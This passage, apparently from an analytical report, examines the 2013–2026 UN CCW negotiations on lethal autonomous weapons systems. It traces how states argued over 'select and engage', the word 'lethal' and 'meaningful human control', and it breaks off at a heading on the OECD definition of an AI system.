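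Any weapon that passes the last test also passes the others, but the reverse is not true. The 2019 wording is so broad that, read literally, it covers a homing missile that a pilot fires at a ship he has chosen, because the missile carries out the attack alone. The breadth of the May 2025 draft depends on whether the machine must do everything that selecting includes or only part of it.

Suppose an analyst studies drone video and marks eight trucks as enemy rocket launchers. A weapon then flies out, selects which of the eight to hit and in what order, and fires without further human approval. The analyst has identified the targets, and the weapon selects and engages them. This is an autonomous weapon under the 2019 report and the November 2024 draft, but not under the texts that require all three functions, because the analyst performed the identification.

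That is the simplest reading, but the weapon still has to recognise each truck when it arrives. If recognising a chosen target counts as identifying it, the machine has performed all three functions and the weapon is covered. The September 2025 definition might have settled this, since it required the machine to scan for potential targets and match them against a profile. Without that wording, two governments can apply the same sentence to the same weapon in good faith and disagree about whether it is covered.

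Sari does not think going back to "or" would solve the problem. He argues that a person who identifies the individual targets has in effect already chosen them, so the machine is only carrying out the attack. He would return to "select and engage", give "select" its broad meaning, and then ask which targeting tasks people do before launch and which they leave to the machine. An advantage of this approach is that it does not depend on the choice between "and" and "or". But his answer to the example is less convincing if the weapon flies for hours, because a truck that was alone when the analyst marked it may later be parked beside a clinic, and the machine still decides when to strike.

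South Africa wanted to change the verbs to require some certainty before an attack, rather than to change the number of functions. Under its proposal, the machine would "positively identify" its target. This confuses defining which weapons the rules cover with setting a requirement for those weapons. A weapon that often mistook buses for tanks could fall outside the definition, and the rules would then not cover one of the weapons that most needed regulating.

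### Targets that people choose in advance

A person specifies the target of every autonomous weapon to some degree, whether as one particular vehicle, a convoy or simply "enemy tanks". The "select and engage" description would exclude every weapon if any human choice of target disqualified it, but would include ordinary guided missiles if no such choice did.

The GGE dealt with this in two clauses. Under an inclusion clause, which first appeared in December 2025, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human has set the characteristics of its targets. An exclusion clause followed in March 2026. Its June version excludes a weapon if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

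The exclusion clause probably derives from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The 2012 directive defined target selection as the determination that "an individual target or a specific group of targets" is to be engaged, and it called a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacked only targets or target groups that an operator had selected. The GGE's clause makes nearly the same distinction, which the United States had by then used for fourteen years, though the similarity doesn't prove that anyone in Geneva copied the directive.

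Pakistan was concerned about the word "group". It told the United Nations meeting on 31 August that, in practice, soldiers define groups of targets by their characteristics. If "all tanks in this district" is a group, the exclusion clause removes almost everything that the inclusion clause had kept. The ICRC shared this concern and proposed "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose each target. The chair objected that this would make "group" redundant, and put "specific" before "group" instead.

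Norway explained this with examples, recorded in the United Nations transcript of 1 September. A vehicle with a particular number plate is a specific target. A convoy of tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group because its members are together in one place and time, even if nobody has selected them individually. Three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield are not a specific group, even if the operator has chosen each of them. On Norway's reading, the exclusion clause would apply to the eight trucks if they were driving together but not if they were scattered across a province, although even then the word "and" might still leave the weapon out.

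Brazil wanted the exclusion clause to apply only if people had also determined the time and circumstances of the attack, because of the time that can pass between launch and strike. A missile reaches its target soon after launch, so whoever fires it has a fair idea of the conditions there, but a loitering munition may search for a chosen target for hours or days while civilians come and go.

The chair tried adding "and the moment of engagement", but delegations disagreed about whether the words would make the description cover more weapons or fewer. Türkiye opposed them because a weapon would have to meet two conditions to fall outside the description, so more weapons would be covered. Nigeria opposed them because it thought fewer would be. Türkiye was right, since an extra condition makes an exclusion narrower.

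Singapore objected that nobody who fires a torpedo at a moving ship knows exactly when it will hit. China noted that since the First World War armies had used weapons set off by their targets, and that the change might class these as autonomous weapons. Britain suggested "circumstances" instead of "moment", the United States suggested "the timing of the attack", and Singapore suggested that planners should take the "anticipated circumstances" into account.

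On the last day, the chair read an agreed understanding into the record. It says a specific group is one that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they set only a category and the machine decides which objects within it to attack, the weapon is covered. This answers Pakistan's worry about "all tanks in this district", but not Brazil's concern about how long a weapon may search, which the understanding doesn't mention. The explanation is in the United Nations transcript rather than the adopted paragraph, so a government that reads only the adopted text may miss it.

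### The British and Chinese alternatives

Rival definitions to "select and engage" included two from permanent members of the UN Security Council. Britain's 2011 doctrine note reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system would understand what its commander was trying to achieve, weigh several courses of action and choose one. By this standard, a weapon that attacks whatever matches a stored radar signal is only automated, no matter how little a human is involved in the attack.

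No existing weapon met the test, so British ministers could say that Britain had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Britain used a similar distinction in Geneva in 2018. Sari cites Britain's view that Phalanx, a gun system that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, can detect targets within the limits its controller sets but cannot detect and select them by its own reasoning.

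In the same month, a House of Lords committee found that the definition was out of step with those of other governments and made it harder for Britain to take part in the debate. The committee recommended changing it, and the Ministry of Defence replied that it had no plans to do so. Yet by 2022 Britain had joined the United States in the joint paper that described autonomy in terms of identification, selection or engagement. In August 2026 the British delegation argued about the words "can" and "circumstances" but did not raise the commander's intent.

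The British test failed mainly because it depended on a machine's understanding, which is hard to observe, and because it left the GGE with nothing to regulate. Allies that already classified their weapons by function had no reason to adopt it.

China's working paper of April 2018 listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

- they carry enough explosive or other means to kill;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
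- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill and maim regardless of conditions or targets;
- they learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what humans expect.

Few armies would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that attacks regardless of its target, because it is as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. The existing laws of war also already forbid indiscriminate attacks. China said at the time that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. Under this definition, it would have given up almost nothing by accepting a ban, because any weapon with an off switch would have been exempt.

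China's list mixes up what a weapon is with what is wrong with it, while the GGE's texts separate the two. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 covers weapons whether or not people can switch them off. It prohibits inherently indiscriminate weapons. Under its rules, states should also prevent weapons from significantly changing their own missions through machine learning and ensure that someone can deactivate them in time. The draft thus keeps three of China's five characteristics, but as faults to prevent. China had moved in the same direction in 2022, when it proposed using the five characteristics to identify "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, banning those, and regulating the rest.

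### Whether to define before making rules

Some delegations wanted a precise description before states negotiated any rules. A government that accepts a rule needs to know which of its weapons it will have to change or give up. Czechia worried about air defences and systems that protect vehicles from incoming rockets, which have to react faster than a person can. India pointed out that the description includes "technological components", many of which have more civilian uses than military ones. Vague wording can also lead governments to sign the same agreement without agreeing on what it means.

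Other states thought negotiations should not wait for an exact definition. Pakistan argued that paragraph 25 only marks out the subject and does not prohibit anything, so its wording does not have to be perfect, and that no instrument under the CCW had begun with a perfect description of its subject. It also warned that a search for precision could narrow the text so much that it permanently excluded dangerous weapons. Ireland called it futile to seek exact wording before negotiations, and Switzerland wanted to leave the final scope to the treaty talks.

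Both sides had a point, but neither fully followed its own advice. Delegations treated the description as provisional when they wanted others to accept it and as permanent when they disliked it. Pakistan said that the wording need not be watertight, then immediately made a careful objection to "group of targets". China warned against vagueness but asked the GGE to delete the inclusion clause, which would have made the paragraph harder to interpret.

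There is a better case for states to agree first on a duty, such as being able to switch a weapon off, and then settle exactly which weapons it covers before it binds anyone. Agreeing on the duty first may help them decide the hard cases, because they can then see what including a weapon would require. The cluster munitions treaty followed roughly this order, but its negotiators had already committed themselves to a ban, which the CCW's members have not done for autonomous weapons.

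### An adopted text and a two-year mandate

In the final week, many states asked the others not to change the wording. Nigeria argued that the June draft was credible because no delegation had got everything it wanted. Switzerland warned that several small changes could together remove important weapons from the text. The United Nations transcript shows that by 3 September Bulgaria wanted to keep the new draft as it stood, and New Zealand was willing to support it if the whole package stayed intact. Norway compared the draft to a very narrow landing strip that any further weakening would make unusable. Chile accepted it as a starting point for later work.

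These appeals protected some parts of the draft better than others. The revised draft of 3 September kept the description of the weapons but omitted a paragraph from the December text, under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. Cuba, Chile and New Zealand all regretted its loss.

Five weeks after the GGE adopted the report, Sari wrote in EJIL: Talk! that the agreement was a significant diplomatic breakthrough but the description itself was a mixed success. He expected the unresolved questions to return in any future negotiations. The evidence supports him, since delegations accepted "identify" without agreeing on its meaning, and accepted "operating together" while disagreeing about whether the phrase changed anything.

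Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members, just over half of the membership, among the states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, but the CCW requires consensus. JURIST reports that at the Review Conference in November, the United States favoured voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The members compromised on a GGE mandate for 2027 and 2028 that leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

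Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Ziegler (2026) reported the result under the title *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

The GGE will therefore return to paragraph 25 without knowing whether the text will become law. The paragraph expressly allows later changes, but any state that wants to widen it, by replacing "and" or limiting how long a weapon may search for its target, will need the consent of governments that prefer the current wording.

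## The word "lethal" in the UN mandate

For years, delegations in Geneva disagreed about whether the word "lethal" in "lethal autonomous weapons systems" limited their work. If it does, a drone that attacks unattended radar stations may fall outside any rules they write, even if it chooses every target itself. In September 2026, they compromised on a few words about loss of life in paragraph 25.

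### From Heyns's report to the mandate

Christof Heyns wrote in April 2013 about "lethal autonomous robotics". The word "lethal" suited his role as UN rapporteur on executions, which covered killings but not damage to property. He asked governments to suspend work on lethal robots until they had agreed on rules, and Stop Killer Robots repeated his request that November.

By then campaigners were using his term alongside their own. In *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement*, Wareham (2013) told the CCW's members that her coalition of 44 organisations wanted a ban on "fully autonomous weapons, also known as lethal autonomous robots". She also supported the mandate then under discussion, although the campaign later asked states to remove "lethal".

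France held the chair in 2013. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013), the French ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, proposed a mandate on Monday 11 November for a three-day informal meeting on "lethal autonomous weapons systems". States adopted the mandate that Friday and extended the meeting to four days.

The French wording probably adapted Heyns's term, replacing "robotics" with "weapons systems", which are the CCW's subject. France's reason for keeping "lethal" is less clear. The CCW has never dealt only with weapons that kill; its 1995 protocol, for example, bans blinding lasers. The Arms Control Association noted that the mandate placed the talks within the convention's "objectives and purposes", which include restricting weapons that injure people excessively.

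The word "lethal" did not come from the Pentagon, whose 2012 directive covered "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force" and let autonomous weapons carry out some non-lethal attacks on equipment, such as electronic jamming, without special approval. The Pentagon therefore used lethality to help decide how closely to examine a weapon, whereas negotiators in Geneva used it to argue about which weapons to discuss at all. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that "engage and destroy the target", whether or not the target is a person.

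As UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* shows, the phrase then passed from the informal expert meetings into the name of the GGE.

### The case against the word

Critics argue that lethality has no basis in the laws of war. Before an attack, a commander must weigh the expected military advantage against the civilian deaths, injuries and property damage that the attack may cause. This rule applies whether or not the weapon is likely to kill. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, governments had already condemned weapons that make death inevitable.

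At a March 2025 session, recorded in the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), Sierra Leone made the legal argument and asked for "lethal" to be removed throughout the draft. The ICRC agreed, and named Pakistan, Finland, Costa Rica and the Philippines among the states that had taken the same view.

Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025) added the practical objection that lethality is an effect of a weapon, not one of its characteristics. A rifle bullet may only wound someone, and a rubber bullet occasionally kills. Classifying weapons by their results would therefore make the same gun lethal in one use and non-lethal in another.

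If "lethal" had to stay, the ICRC suggested defining it as the ability to kill or injure people, or to damage, destroy or neutralise objects. Colombia and Peru supported this. The definition would have departed from the word's ordinary meaning and removed nearly all of its effect, but it would have let states keep their mandate and discuss every autonomous weapon.

### The case for a narrower reading

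Varella (2025), a critic of the opposing positions, describes them in *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice*. Russia argued that lethality "as a very minimum" requires ending lives. It accepted that the word might also cover harm to people's health, but not damage to objects. Singapore wanted to limit the word to weapons "designed to kill". Israel, South Korea and the United States also supported narrow readings.

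Israel gave the fullest reasons in the United Nations transcript for limiting the talks to lethal weapons. It argued that the mandate was about lethal weapons, and that including non-lethal force could draw the group into subjects such as policing, where the CCW has neither authority nor expertise. It added that the talks already had enough unsolved problems. Israel also opposed defining lethality, because earlier meetings had shown how far apart delegations were.

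Israel's concern about policing is reasonable. Without some limit, arms-control diplomats could end up discussing automatic tear-gas dispensers in prisons. But states could exclude policing by limiting the rules to armed conflict, without also excluding weapons that damage objects.

Norway replied that covering only weapons designed to kill people would limit the group to discussing anti-personnel systems. Switzerland worried about combining this limit with the requirement that a machine identify, select and engage its target. Each would exclude some weapons, and together they would leave only a small number.

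The dispute affects what the rules say as well as which weapons they cover. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. As an example of a target this would rule out, it describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, because a weapon sent against the bus may arrive after it has returned to civilian use. A definition limited to weapons meant to kill people would cover the weapons the ICRC wants to ban but could leave out many of those it wants to restrict.

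### The December 2025 clause

The chair tried to keep the word while limiting its effect. His September 2025 draft still had a paragraph about "lethal", which Stop Killer Robots welcomed because it made clear that the word did not narrow the discussion. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair then removed the text defining the word and replaced "death" with "loss of life".

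Under clause B of the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, a system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system if someone can use it in a way that "does not result in loss of life". The clause gives damage to objects and injury to people as examples. An autonomous weapon can therefore meet the description even if its owner uses it only against empty trucks.

However, the clause concerns the use of something that is already a "LAWS", so it does not settle whether a machine that cannot kill anyone is one. Critics could treat the clause as a broad explanation of "lethal", while Italy and Australia read it as covering lethal weapons used for a non-lethal purpose. Both interpretations fit the wording, which probably made the clause easier to accept.

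### From "lethal force" to "loss of life"

The dispute returned on 31 August 2026. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, Russia wanted to add "causing death to a person" after "engage a target". It argued that lethality was integral to the mandate, and that without these words the description would cover attacks that damaged only infrastructure. The United States preferred "with lethal force". France thought states should not define lethality, since the laws of war do not.

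South Korea argued that the American phrase would change little. In the afternoon session, recorded in another United Nations transcript, it described clause B as one half of a bargain. States had kept "lethal", in its plain meaning, because it was in the mandate. In return, they had agreed that non-fatal use would not exclude a weapon. Adding "with lethal force" to the opening sentence would only state the first half of the bargain more clearly, and most of those who wanted the phrase did not oppose the second half.

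The chair put "with lethal force" into his revised text, and about a dozen delegations objected or expressed doubts. Panama asked what would happen if a civilian lost a limb in an attack by an autonomous weapon but survived. The chair replied that he needed the phrase to get consensus and that clause B protected Panama's position. Austria still thought the phrase contradicted that clause. Cuba pointed out that the group's text also prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, which a weapon can cause without killing.

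Several delegations offered alternatives:

- Switzerland suggested "with force", which the United States said it could consider.
- Brazil suggested "physical force", to exclude systems with no physical effects without making death a condition.
- Russia suggested "lethal consequences", because international law does not define "lethal force".
- China, which wanted a test based on design, feared that the description might otherwise include a device for lighting or marking a battlefield that killed someone by accident.

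The chair and Pakistan objected to a definition that described the result of an attack, because nobody would know whether a system was a LAWS until it had fired. Pakistan was willing to consider "lethal force" if it meant the kind of force a system could apply, and if clause B stayed. Russia had accepted clause B only if lethality appeared in the opening sentence.

The adopted text does mention a result. As EJIL: Talk! quotes it, the system must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". This is close to Russia's "lethal consequences" and repeats a phrase from clause B. The words "is capable of" largely resolve Pakistan's objection, since a weapon can be capable of killing before anyone fires it.

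The new phrase avoids an undefined legal term, but it may be narrower than the one it replaced. The chair had explained "lethal force" in its criminal law sense, as force that a reasonable person would think likely to cause death or serious injury. A weapon that tore off limbs without killing could have met that definition, but "loss of life" does not include serious injury.

The December clause survived as paragraph 25(b). Before the adoption on 4 September, the chair said for the record that the opening sentence and the subparagraphs formed "a single package". He also explained, according to the United Nations transcript, that "is capable of" governs everything after it, including how the system engages a target. Any system with the stated capability counts, whatever effect a particular use has.

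### Three systems under the adopted wording

The table shows how three tests apply to an anti-radar drone, a sentry gun and a microwave device that stops vehicles by burning out their electronics. Each machine is assumed to identify, select and engage its own targets after people have set only a category of target.

| | Designed to kill (Singapore's reading, 2025) | Capable of killing (adopted text, 2026) | Capable of killing, injuring or damaging (ICRC's proposal, 2025) |
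|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-radar drone | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Armed sentry gun | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microwave device | No | Probably not | Yes |

Because of the critics, the adopted sentence covers the anti-radar drone. Engineers built the drone to destroy equipment, so a test based on design would probably have excluded it. But its explosive warhead can kill the crew of a staffed radar, and the sentence does not require the target itself to be a person. Under paragraph 25(b), the drone counts even when nobody is near the radar.

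A sentry gun counts as a lethal autonomous weapon if it can find, choose and shoot people by itself, but not if a guard has to approve every shot. A gun loaded with rubber bullets still counts if it can also fire live ones. According to the chair's explanation, a gun should also count if soldiers are ordered not to use its automatic mode, because the order does not remove its ability to fire on its own. South Korea and Israel have installed armed sentry guns near their borders. A narrow reading of "lethal" would not have exempted these guns, so wanting to protect them does not explain why the two governments supported that reading.

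The vehicle-disabling system is harder to classify. If it stops a truck by firing an explosive into the engine, it is covered because it can kill the driver, but the microwave device normally injures nobody. On 31 August Senegal asked whether states should exclude autonomous systems that lack lethal force, and the chair answered that 25(b) included them. Four days later he tied 25(b) to systems "with the mentioned capability", which the microwave device does not seem to have. The later statement is the better guide because he made it to record how the group understood the final text.

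The condition would be almost meaningless if the device counted as capable of killing because a truck that suddenly loses power may crash, since nearly any interference with a vehicle can cause an accident. If the device is outside the description, the general laws of war apply to it but the GGE's provisions on testing, predictability and human control do not, even if it disables ambulances on the way to a hospital.

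Few conventional weapons are in this gap, because most weapons powerful enough to destroy a vehicle can also kill its driver. The gap matters more for electronic weapons and for devices that injure without killing. An autonomous laser that only blinded people would fall outside paragraph 25, although the 1995 protocol would still forbid it.

### The advantage of being in the mandate

The 2013 wording let Russia, Israel and South Korea argue that the group had no authority to look beyond lethal systems, whether or not a narrow scope was wise. States that wanted to remove "lethal" needed consensus. If the mandate had covered "autonomous weapons systems" instead, those three governments would have had to ask for the word to be added, and any state could have refused.

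Many states tried to remove "lethal" and failed, so its survival is stronger evidence of lock-in than the survival of "select and engage". But the mandate did not fix the word's meaning. It was compatible with both Singapore's "designed to kill" and the ICRC's definition, which included damage to objects. The description adopted in 2026 lies between the two because states bargained over it, and some powerful states would probably have sought a narrow scope under any title.

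Stop Killer Robots said in 2025 that it still wanted "lethal" removed once states begin negotiating a treaty. Inside the CCW, a single objection could again prevent that. A conference that allowed voting could drop the word, much as the landmine negotiators dropped "primarily" after they left the CCW.

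## Meaningful human control and its rival wordings

In April 2013 a small British campaign group called Article 36 published a paper on UK policy on autonomous weapons. The group takes its name from the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons. British ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control, and Article 36 wanted to know what kind of control they meant. The group proposed "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

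"Select and engage" and "lethal" affect which weapons the rules cover. Article 36's phrase, "meaningful human control", is about what people must do with those weapons. The group had no vote in Geneva, so the phrase is a fair test of whether campaigners can set the terms of a negotiation.

In this paper and later ones, Article 36 reasoned from two cases that it expected nearly everyone to reject. In one, a machine uses force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a fire button whenever a computer recommends it, without knowing what the weapon will hit or why. That person does control the weapon in a sense, and Article 36 used the word "meaningful" to exclude this kind of control. The group named three requirements: the people responsible must have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, one of them must take a positive action to start the attack, and they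 must be accountable for the outcome.

Article 36 did not specify how much information is adequate or how long a single attack may last. It wanted governments to accept that there was a standard and then work out its content together. In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who wrote a briefing for the group, preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" because "meaningful" was general and did not vary with context, but the GGE's 2025 draft used "context-appropriate".

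### Control and judgement

The Pentagon's wording came five months before Article 36's. Directive 3000.09 of 2012 required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In 2018 the United States told the GGE that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible because no fixed level would suit every weapon and mission.

Control is the ability to make a weapon do what its user intends, which includes keeping it within limits. Judgement is deciding whether an attack is lawful and worth making. A commander who studies a valley for an hour, correctly concludes that it holds only enemy tanks, and launches a munition that nobody can recall has exercised judgement but may have little control afterwards. An operator who can stop a weapon at any moment but approves each target after a two-second glance has control but exercises hardly any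 judgement.

The 2018 American paper used an operator much like the second one to argue against "control", so both sides objected to the same kind of button-pressing operator. They differ over the commander, and over what should happen if refugees enter the valley after the launch. The commander's judgement at launch may be enough under the American wording, but Article 36's wording also requires him to have some control over where and for how long the weapon can strike.

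Word choice can also matter in a contract. In early 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the American military use its models. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, quotes the contract's alleged wording, which bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A directive that requires human judgement does not obviously require human control, so the clause may forbid very little.

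### From "responsibility" to "context-appropriate"

The GGE's 2019 guiding principles used neither formula. According to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), states agreed that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained". Another principle mentioned "human-machine interaction", which could take various forms. Responsibility is easier for states to accept than control because a court can assign it afterwards, even to a commander who could not have stopped the weapon.

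In 2023 the GGE agreed on conclusions about limiting a weapon's targets and the duration and scope of its operation, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group therefore had some of the practical measures before it had a phrase for them. The chair's draft of November 2024 went further and prohibited systems that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement".

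This was close to what campaigners wanted, apart from the adjective. Human Rights Watch calls for a treaty that bans weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control, bans those that target people, and allows the rest only under meaningful human control.

In 2025 the chair submitted a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and the critical functions of autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists it alongside a paper from eleven European governments on "the human element". The November wording had put "control" before "judgement", but "human" preceded both nouns in each version. Reaching Critical Will (2025) reports that delegations were still debating what the term meant that September.

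In the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, the phrase no longer determined whether a weapon was illegal. The draft describes human judgement and control as "needed" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law, but its prohibitions depend on a weapon's effects, on whom an attack is aimed at, or on whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully. Acheson (2026) notes in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the chair had also moved the phrase out of the part that restates existing law. Leaving it there would have implied that it already bound every state.

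| Date | Text | Wording | Role of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Pentagon directive | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | A requirement for weapon design |
| 2013 | Article 36's paper | "meaningful human control" | A condition for every attack |
| 2019 | GGE guiding principles | "human responsibility" | A general principle |
| November 2024 | GGE draft | "context-appropriate human control and judgement" | A ban on systems without it |
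| December 2025 | GGE draft | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Needed for compliance with the law |
| September 2026 | GGE report | "control and human judgment" | Needed for compliance with the law |

### The measures attached to the phrase

The December draft lists five measures by which states "should" ensure judgement and control:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
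- The people responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning.
- Someone can deactivate it in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- It operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

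Limits on time and area keep a commander's judgement from going out of date. If civilian vehicles enter the search area at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance that at least one has arrived after t hours is 1 − e^(−t/10). That is under 2% for a ten-minute search and about 63% for a ten-hour one. Doubling the area would roughly double the rate of arrivals.

If a limit on engagements makes the weapon stop after two strikes and wait for new authorisation, one mistaken judgement can lead to at most two wrong strikes. This measure is the closest to Article 36's original demand for control over "individual attacks", a phrase campaigners have often replaced with the broader "use of force".

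None of the limits is numerical, so a weapon confined to one province for one year would have both a geographical and a temporal limit. The ICRC pointed out the lack of numbers in the main September 2026 debate on control, according to the United Nations transcript, as a reason not to weaken the measures any further. The "and/or" means that a weapon nobody can recall may satisfy the fourth measure if it eventually switches itself off.

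The fifth measure had been dropped by July 2026, and in August the ICRC asked states to restore a limit on the kinds of objects that autonomous weapons may attack. During the final session, the chair also proposed deleting "number of engagements". Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the number of engagements but wanted the deleted phrase restored because commanders could apply it directly. Nigeria, Ireland, Egypt and Portugal also wanted it restored, while Denmark welcomed the deletion.

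China told the same meeting that human control should be the core of the provision, but then asked to remove the limits on scale, duration and area, keeping only the one on types of targets. A week after the report's adoption, Russia also called human control important for compliance with the law but wanted to leave its "specific forms and methods" to each state, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. So a government can support the words "human control" while opposing most of the measures that would put them into effect.

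Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. Israel wanted to list them as measures that control "can include, where appropriate", and Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC considered all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. The chair's introductory wording avoided the question, and Norway called it "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Bangladesh feared that such language would turn essential safeguards into options.

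### Moving the word "human"

In March 2026 the United States rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to Varella, many delegations found this too weak to protect civilians. Pakistan later objected that "care" is a standard of conduct, whereas control requires a capacity to act. A diligent commander could meet that standard even with no way to limit what the weapon did next.

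By the summer the draft required "human judgement and control" and stated that this did not mean constant direct human control. At the final session the chair proposed "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the earlier word order could suggest that a person had to supervise the weapon continuously. Britain argued that human control is only part of a wider set of controls, some of them built into the weapon or its governance, and that human judgement is what must remain.

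Pakistan objected that, with "human" attached only to "judgment", readers might think a machine could control itself. That reading was plausible, since Finland said in the same debate that every weapon has a point of no return for its operator, but that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could still abort an attack. Bonnie Docherty, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), also urged states to link "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the next sentence made clear that humans exercise control.

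The next sentence caused a more serious argument. The chair's proposal let people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with the laws of war. Norway took this to mean a decision before activation would be enough, although the law can require people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan warned that the determination could substitute for control. Israel objected that the sentence was too strict, because it might require a human decision for each use.

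Ireland proposed that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway did not think the proposal required constant supervision, only that someone be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one. This reading is reasonable, and it would matter mainly for weapons that search for hours. Singapore's missile defences might need no new judgement between detection and firing, provided their operators had set sensible limits beforehand.

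The adopted report kept the chair's order. When he presented it a week later, he described a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", a specification of how people exercise them, and a set of measures. The phrase "applicable in armed conflict" follows an American suggestion that several delegations had supported as a compromise.

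The measures survived in some form. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told delegations on 3 September that one subparagraph, apparently the one on operational limits, was essentially the 2023 language with clarifications. The next day, Türkiye referred to a provision on mission parameters, which it took to allow autonomous navigation and self-protection within limits a human had already authorised.

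### New duties or old ones

In its disclaimer before the adoption, Türkiye also said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond the existing laws of war. According to the United Nations transcript, it further understood that they do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Earlier that week, Israel had similarly described control and judgement as possible means of complying with the law rather than rules in their own right.

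The objection is partly correct, since no article of the Geneva Conventions contains the words "human control". But the ICRC argues that existing law already requires people who use a weapon to be able to anticipate, direct and limit its effects, and that they cannot do so without controlling those effects in the circumstances of each attack. This may not require direct control over the weapon itself. Denmark, which has not campaigned for a ban, also found no explicit rule in the law but thought that compliance always required some human involvement.

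Pakistan answered in March that states should ask whether a safeguard meets this century's dangers, not whether its words appear in older treaties. That is the better test for a new instrument, because words that only restated existing duties would give states little beyond a shared interpretation. Türkiye's statement makes even that harder to claim.

Critics complained that states had diluted control, and Morales (2026) reported the outcome that way in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, for the Spanish newspaper Público. During the final session, two civil society organisations held an event whose title, listed by UNODA, included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". Austria, which supports a treaty, told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch was milder, saying in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations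 Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

The new word order accounts for only a small part of the dilution. The larger part came between November 2024 and December 2025, when the lack of human control stopped being a ground for prohibiting a weapon. After that, delegations were arguing about how to describe a requirement whose breach would not by itself make a weapon illegal.

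The vague wording can be defended on the grounds that it kept the objectors in the negotiations. The United States had refused "human control" in March, and Russia opposed any new restrictions, yet both joined the consensus in September. Ukraine told the GGE that leaving a term undefined can be a deliberate strategy, but that states should choose it "with our eyes open". It wanted criteria to accompany the undefined terms so that nobody could use the lack of a definition to evade the law.

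Ukraine's advice would have worked better if the objectors had disliked only the phrase, but several of them also wanted to loosen the criteria. Reaching consensus therefore meant making the measures vague as well. The compromise did not produce a treaty mandate, but it left the GGE with an adopted text that mentions control, which delegations can try to strengthen.

Article 36 did not get its phrase into that text, but some of the idea is there, since the measures concern what a weapon can do after launch as well as what its commander thought beforehand. The group was not solely responsible for this, because British ministers and the ICRC had their own reasons to talk about control. The text does not adopt the Pentagon's whole formula either, although it now puts "human" next to "judgment", as the 2012 directive did. Campaigners helped make control a subject that the GGE could not avoid,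 but the states with a veto had more say over what control would require.

The original phrase, "meaningful human control", remains in use outside the negotiated text. Stop Killer Robots used it in August 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres left out "meaningful" in 2023 when he called for a ban on weapons that function "without human control or oversight", as UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* records. The ICRC's August paper gives the word a practical meaning by treating realistic testing and predictable behaviour as essential to "ensuring that human control is meaningful", since an operator cannot usefully limit a weapon without knowing how it will behave.

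## The OECD definition of an AI system

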